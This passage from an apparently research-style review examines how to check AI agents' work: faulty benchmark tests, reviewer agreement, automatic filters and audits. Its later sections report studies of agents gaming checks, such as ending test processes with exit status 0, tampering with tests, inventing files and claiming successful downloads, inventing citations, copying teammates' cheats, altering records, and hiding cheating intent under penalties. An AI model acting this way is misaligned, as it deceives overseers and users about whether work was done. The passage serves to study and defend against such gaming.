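METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. The faulty tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

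A failed test therefore becomes weaker evidence against a patch as agents improve and solve nearly all the sound tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, at least a tenth of the tasks are broken but still count as successes.

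### Everyday requests and freelance projects

Many requests have no test suite and more than one good answer. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 77 such tasks, including planning trips, comparing products and finding a studio to rent. They fixed the criteria for success in advance and left the agent free to choose the answer.

In the rental task, the agent recommends one to three properties. A program recalculates the monthly costs and checks them against the user's limits. Another check opens the listing pages the agent cited and compares them with the agent's claims about rent and availability. A model then reads the recommendation with both sets of findings and scores each part from 1 to 5. A task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

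Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, passing 54.55% of the tasks. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.30% of runs passed. The best agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. Cheaper agents lost points in every category, particularly for omitting files, using the wrong format and overlooking needs that the user had only implied.

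These rates exclude crashes and timeouts, because the researchers repeated those runs until they had a clean one. The scores also depend on when the artifacts are checked. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same deliverables 30 days later, the average fell from 68.98% to 61.42% as prices and other details on the web changed. An artifact that was valid on delivery can therefore fail a later check through no fault of the agent.

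The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard by requiring work that a paying client would accept. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, design and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare each deliverable with one a paid professional made for the same project, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An agent gets credit only if its work is at least as good.

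When the index launched, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The failures in the index include missing, corrupt and incomplete deliverables, and a program could detect many of these. Other deliverables open normally and contain everything the client requested, but are worse than the professional's.

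### How far to trust the reviewers

Expert reviewers often disagree, particularly when nobody has written down what they should check. When two members of Wu's team first tried their rubric on 24 artifacts, they gave the same final badge in only 54.2% of cases. For example, one might require a full reproduction for the Functional badge while the other accepted a representative run. After they clarified the rules, their agreement on 60 other artifacts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

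Quality is harder to score consistently. In *EverydayBench*, two people using the same rubric agreed with a kappa of only 0.642, and the model judge agreed with them about as well (0.628). When people disagree this much, it is hard to recognise a better judge.

The 68% acceptance rate for human patches in METR's study is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. An agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%.

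Reviewers may also care more about polish than the user does. METR's maintainers rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The unadjusted test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the merge rate, but counting every patch rated more than 80% ready as a success reduced the gap to 23.8 points. So perhaps a third of the unadjusted gap came from patches that needed only finishing touches, which matter more to a maintainer who has to look after the code for years than to someone who needs a script to work once.

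Reviewers can also miss a failure when an artifact looks polished. In *AgentSWE*, a model read the source code of each agent built from scratch, without running it, and scored its quality. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, those that later scored zero in use averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the rest averaged 45.8. Human experts might have noticed more, but they would also be wise to run the program before judging it.

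The main obstacle to expert review is the labor it takes. EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, needed 98 people to review artifacts in 2025. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers examine each of 286 suspicious tasks, or 1,430 reviews. ArtifactCopilot, which produces reports for reviewers, costs about 13 cents per artifact. Reviewers who had its reports felt more confident than those who didn't, and they agreed with the report in 15 of 16 reviews. The reports may have been right, or the reviewers may have deferred to them, but the study was too small to tell.

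### Automatic checks to run first

A good first filter removes work that no reviewer would accept and keeps nearly all the work that a reviewer would accept. It doesn't have to identify good work. By this standard, several of the weaker checks are still worth running before anyone reads the artifact.

| Automatic check | What to do when it fails |
|---|---|
| The files exist and open, and the program starts | Return the error to the agent |
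| Totals, formats and stated limits are correct | Return the error to the agent |
| The project's tests pass | Reject by default, but check the test if strong agents keep failing it |
| A fresh run reproduces the result | Ask the agent to repair the script or explain the difference |
| A security scanner finds nothing | Ask a person to examine the warning |
| The cited pages support the claims | Treat a contradiction as an error and an unavailable page as unverified |

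Tests save a lot of reviewing as long as the agent can't edit them. METR's five models made 475 attempts, of which 265 passed, so running the tests first removed 44% of the patches. Security warnings are a weaker basis for automatic rejection, because about a third of those Bai and colleagues examined were false alarms.

Huang and colleagues pass the results of their checks to the judge, and no single check decides the outcome. This makes sense when a check fails because a web page happens to be offline, but a rental over the user's budget should fail however well the agent presents it.

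After these checks, reviewers can focus on whether the work answers the request and whether the evidence supports its claims. They should also review a random sample of the rejected work, as METR did with its 31 failing patches, because otherwise nobody would notice if a test were rejecting good work.

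## How status codes and artifact checks are gamed

Running tests before a human review saves work only while passing them is good evidence that the work was done correctly. Passing can become weaker evidence once developers train or select agents by their test results. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable when people make it a target. An agent that nobody has trained on a check usually passes it by doing the work, but training on the check rewards every way of passing, including ways that skip the work. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, such training cut the share of accepted runs that were right from 78.6% to 64.8%.

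Training can turn a rare exploit into the most common method. Suppose honest attempts pass a check 40% of the time and are always right when they pass, while attempts that exploit a flaw in the check pass 95% of the time and are always wrong. At first, 1% of attempts exploit the flaw. If each round of training changes the share of each method in proportion to its pass rate, the odds that an attempt exploits the flaw grow by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, per round.

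| | Before training | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use the flaw | 1% | 91% |
| Attempts that pass | 41% | 90% |
| Attempts that produce the right result | 40% | 4% |

A check can keep cheating from spreading without catching every cheat. If it let only 30% of cheats through, honest attempts would pass more often than cheats and gradually replace them. But cheating would still spread on tasks that the agent can do honestly only 5% of the time, so the hardest tasks need the strictest checks.

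In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models a maths task that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the tests. The researchers could therefore compare the proxy reward (whether the tests passed) with the true one (whether the maths was right). Cheating in just 1% of the examples a model learned to imitate was enough to teach it to cheat, and later reinforcement learning amplified this behaviour.

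Besides learning to game checks in training, an agent can take a shortcut to pass one within a single run, for instance by making up a file when a download fails. A pass can also be misleading without any cheating if the agent comes across the answer somewhere the evaluator didn't mean it to look.

### Exit status as a reward

Many coding tasks used in training run a test command and give a reward if it returns 0. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models in such training learned to end the test process with status 0 before any test could fail. The models also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

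Later studies reproduced the cheating more consistently than the broader misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in March 2026. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the Institute's models reliably learned to cheat but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b, which the Institute had also used, and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks. Unlike the earlier researchers, they didn't first teach the models that the exploits existed. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But their misalignment scores were about zero on six broader tests, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

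Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks without developing a general drive to cheat, though they acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) suggests otherwise. It first trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used coding problems that a model could pass by exiting before the tests ran. The documents did not prevent broader misalignment. It is therefore unsettled whether reward hacking leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. For judging runs, it matters more that training can teach a model to produce an exit status of 0 without doing the work.

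Models vary in how readily they learn to game checks. *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so the two seem to differ more in their tendency to cheat than in their ability to do so.

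The obvious remedy is to prevent the agent from accessing the check. EleutherAI grades each solution with both a flawed checker and a secure one, and treats a gap between the two scores as a sign of cheating. The gap overstates cheating somewhat, because code with honest mistakes can also pass the flawed checker.

Protecting the test files may not be enough. Yudelson and Ivanov built one group of tasks so that no single trick should work on all of them. The tests varied, the agent couldn't always overwrite them, and all they had in common was a test command that returned 0 if and only if the test succeeded. Both models found a way to make the command return 0 regardless of what their code did. It is safer to copy the finished code to a clean machine, run the tests there and require a separate result for every test, though this doesn't fix any flaws in the tests themselves.

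### Files and references that look right

An artifact check can accept a bad artifact without any tampering, because a language model can easily write something with the right form. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examines agents that face ordinary obstacles such as broken tools or inaccessible files. In one example, an agent reports a successful download after making up the file, and the made-up file could pass any structural check. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues more generally that agents optimised to produce results will sometimes misreport when they would otherwise fail.

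References are a good place to measure this, since a model can write one in seconds and anyone can later check whether the work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. They measured the share of references whose titles matched no known work and subtracted the share from before chatbots became common. By August 2025, the excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, a social science archive, and between 0.2% and 0.4% on the other three. If the trend continued through December, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

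Existing safeguards missed most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When biology preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. Smaller counts also show the problem growing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 a year later.

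Most of these papers have human authors, who probably copied a model's suggestion without checking it. In Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, the papers came entirely from AI systems. The researchers gave five systems the same five computing problems, collected 15 papers from each, and compared the papers with their references and code:

| System | Invented references | Reported scores that reproduced | Methods that matched the code |
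|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Passing one check is weak evidence that a run will pass the others. AI Scientist v2 looks up its references in a database and invented none, but fewer than half of its scores reproduced. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had picked a score from a different stage of the experiments. DeepScientist invented a fifth of its references, but nearly all its scores reproduced.

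Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne to meet the standard behind this audit, so its near-perfect results don't show how it would do on faults the audit omits. An automated reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers. The audit also missed at least one cheat. A program by AI-Researcher raised its score on a data-layout task by moving values into the wrong columns, which ruined the table. DeepScientist submitted a program that used the same trick, but the audit didn't count it because only two of the five model judges flagged it.

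A working link is even weaker evidence than an existing paper. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required a report with web citations. GPT-5.4's links all worked, and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but the linked pages supported only 47.7% of the cited claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 76.8% supported. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, its support rate fell from 79% to 17%, while its links remained as good as before.

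These rates may understate support, because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. Newer models may also do better. But the gap between relevance and support is too wide for a link check to replace reading the page.

A link check no longer helps to tell careful reports from careless ones once agents can use it to remove nearly all their dead links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 3–13% of cited web addresses had probably never existed. With a tool that tests links, GPT-5.1 cut its share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%. The lower rate is still an improvement for readers.

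Rerunning the code, as Meng and colleagues did, catches invented or selectively reported scores but not faults in the input, as the agents that chose BSF-71 showed. It also doesn't apply to most prose.

### Right answers from the wrong source

A correct answer can also be poor evidence of ability. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term "success provenance" for whether an agent succeeded using the information it was meant to use. They gave three models 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and let them look up information in four ways. Each model answered each question under three conditions. In the first, it had only the permitted sources. In the second, one source also contained a sentence stating the correct answer. In the third, the added sentence stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

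| Model | Permitted sources only | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The wrong answer serves as a control, because both versions would help if models benefited merely from having an extra sentence to read. The models scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so many of their successes depended on being given the right value. Part of that difference arose because the wrong answer lowered scores to 7 or 8 points below what the models achieved with only the permitted sources.

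Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 5.0 points with permitted sources, but scored 0.6 points below it when the correct answer was available, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

An auditor could search a run's record for a source that gives the answer away. For each source, Luo and Peng multiplied the share of the question's words it contained by the share of the answer's words it contained, and used the highest product as the run's score. This score separated leaked answers from honestly earned ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. They then split the answer across two sources so that neither was enough alone. The models still scored 12 to 15 points higher with the correct value than with the wrong one, but the detector's AUROC fell to 0.38 for one model and 0.14 for the other.

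An artifact chain wouldn't reveal this problem either, unless the auditor knew which sources the agent was allowed to use. The chain could accurately link the answer to the source that leaked it. Evaluators can block such sources in a benchmark, but many real tasks need the open web. Luo and Peng's test requires a known answer and a planted source, so it can audit a benchmark but not an ordinary run. Because they planted the answers, their results don't show how often leaks happen. The three models they tested are also small and old.

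### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's accepted output becomes an example for another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, and in many of them agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

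| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But rejecting a cheat clearly didn't undo its effect on the agents that saw it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

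Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated when the instructions left that sentence out. But agents also copied rejected cheats, probably because a teammate's cheat supplies working code.

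Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

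Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied more than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

These rates come from an extreme case in which honest agents had no way to pass. Most tests can be passed honestly, but OpenAI estimates that 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, which suggests that faulty tests are common enough to matter.

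Vaid recommends letting honest agents warn the team before work is accepted, and accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A warning in the team's chat held cheating to 20% when the cheat was unlabelled in the shared record, but 82% of agents still cheated when it was already recorded as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help more than labelling them, but Vaid didn't test this.

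### Who writes the record

In deployments that Anthropic simulated, agents altered records and mislabelled a transcript, so an artifact chain written by the agent is weak evidence. Having the harness write the record helps, but that record can also be incomplete.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness omit or invent a message in its record of each of 28 runs. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 records, because they were false when written and the chain detects only later changes. Omissions also happen by accident. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's requests and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections.

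One remedy is to keep a separate ledger, outside the harness, of the traffic between the model and the harness. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. Models given only the harness's record did much worse. One detected 49% of alterations in a similar test, and another detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records.

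A second log helps only if someone independent keeps it and it covers every way the agent can act. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that one authentic entry can prove an agent did something forbidden, but proving it never did requires a log that would have captured any such action. If the party under audit supplies the log, signatures on it can't show that it would have.

### Hidden criteria, audits and honest failure

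Hidden tests catch code written only to fit the visible ones. They gradually become less effective at this if training uses their results as a reward, because each result reveals a little about what they contain. They can also fail honest work if they check for something the user never asked for, as some SWE-bench tests did by requiring function names that the task didn't mention.

Human audits are harder to anticipate, especially if the auditor can see more than the finished document. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which auditors looked for hidden faults in AI-written research. Audits of the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, hardly better than guessing, while audits that included the files behind it were 81.5% accurate. The reviewers in *FARS* (2026), a project that generated 166 papers automatically, therefore compare manuscripts with their code,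 logs and raw data.

Auditing a random sample is cheaper than auditing everything, but a small sample deters cheating only if the penalty is large. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, every cheat passes unless an audit catches it, and a caught cheat loses *L* points. If auditors check a fraction *a* of runs and recognise every cheat, the average score from cheating is

(1 − *a*) − *aL* = 1 − *a*(1 + *L*).

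With 5% of runs audited and an honest success rate of 40%, the penalty has to exceed 11 points before honest work scores better. Auditing 20% of runs would lower that threshold to 2 points.

Penalties can backfire if developers use them in training. Vaid cites research in which a penalty based on a model's written reasoning led it to keep cheating while hiding its intent. It is safer to keep some audits out of training and use them only to estimate how often cheating happens.

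Agents also need a reward for admitting failure. If an honest report of an impossible task scores 0, even a risky cheat may score better on average. With a penalty of 15 points and 5% of runs audited, cheating averages 0.2 points, so a credit of 0.25 for an honest report would beat it. But too large a credit would reward agents for giving up on hard tasks. To prevent this, the literature-review contract has the harness confirm that a paper is unavailable before recording a justified stop. Vaid's agents could report the faulty test, but the experiments didn't vary the credit for doing so, so they don't show how much a credit would help.

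### Which is easier to game

Exit status is easier to game than a structural check when the agent controls the process that returns it. The agent only has to return 0, and Yudelson and Ivanov found that the same trick can work on unrelated tasks. A structural check requires more, such as a table with twelve rows or a report with seven sections, and the required form changes from task to task.

Structural checks, such as whether a table has twelve rows, are harder to protect than exit status. Running the tests on a clean machine stops an agent from faking their exit status, but it doesn't help with structural checks, because an invented table with twelve rows passes on any machine. Inventing such a table is also close to what language models do by default, and a monitor that looks for tampering won't catch it because no tampering is involved. A better defence is to compare the table's contents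 with something the agent didn't write, though the check is then no longer purely structural.

This comparison rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The training experiments described here mostly used coding tasks, while the reference studies counted faults in finished papers and reports without training anyone to pass a reference check. Neither set of studies shows how quickly the same agent would learn to game each kind of check. A direct test could train two copies of one model on the same data-analysis tasks, reward one for exiting with status 0 and the other for producing correctly structured files, and score both against answers that neither had seen.
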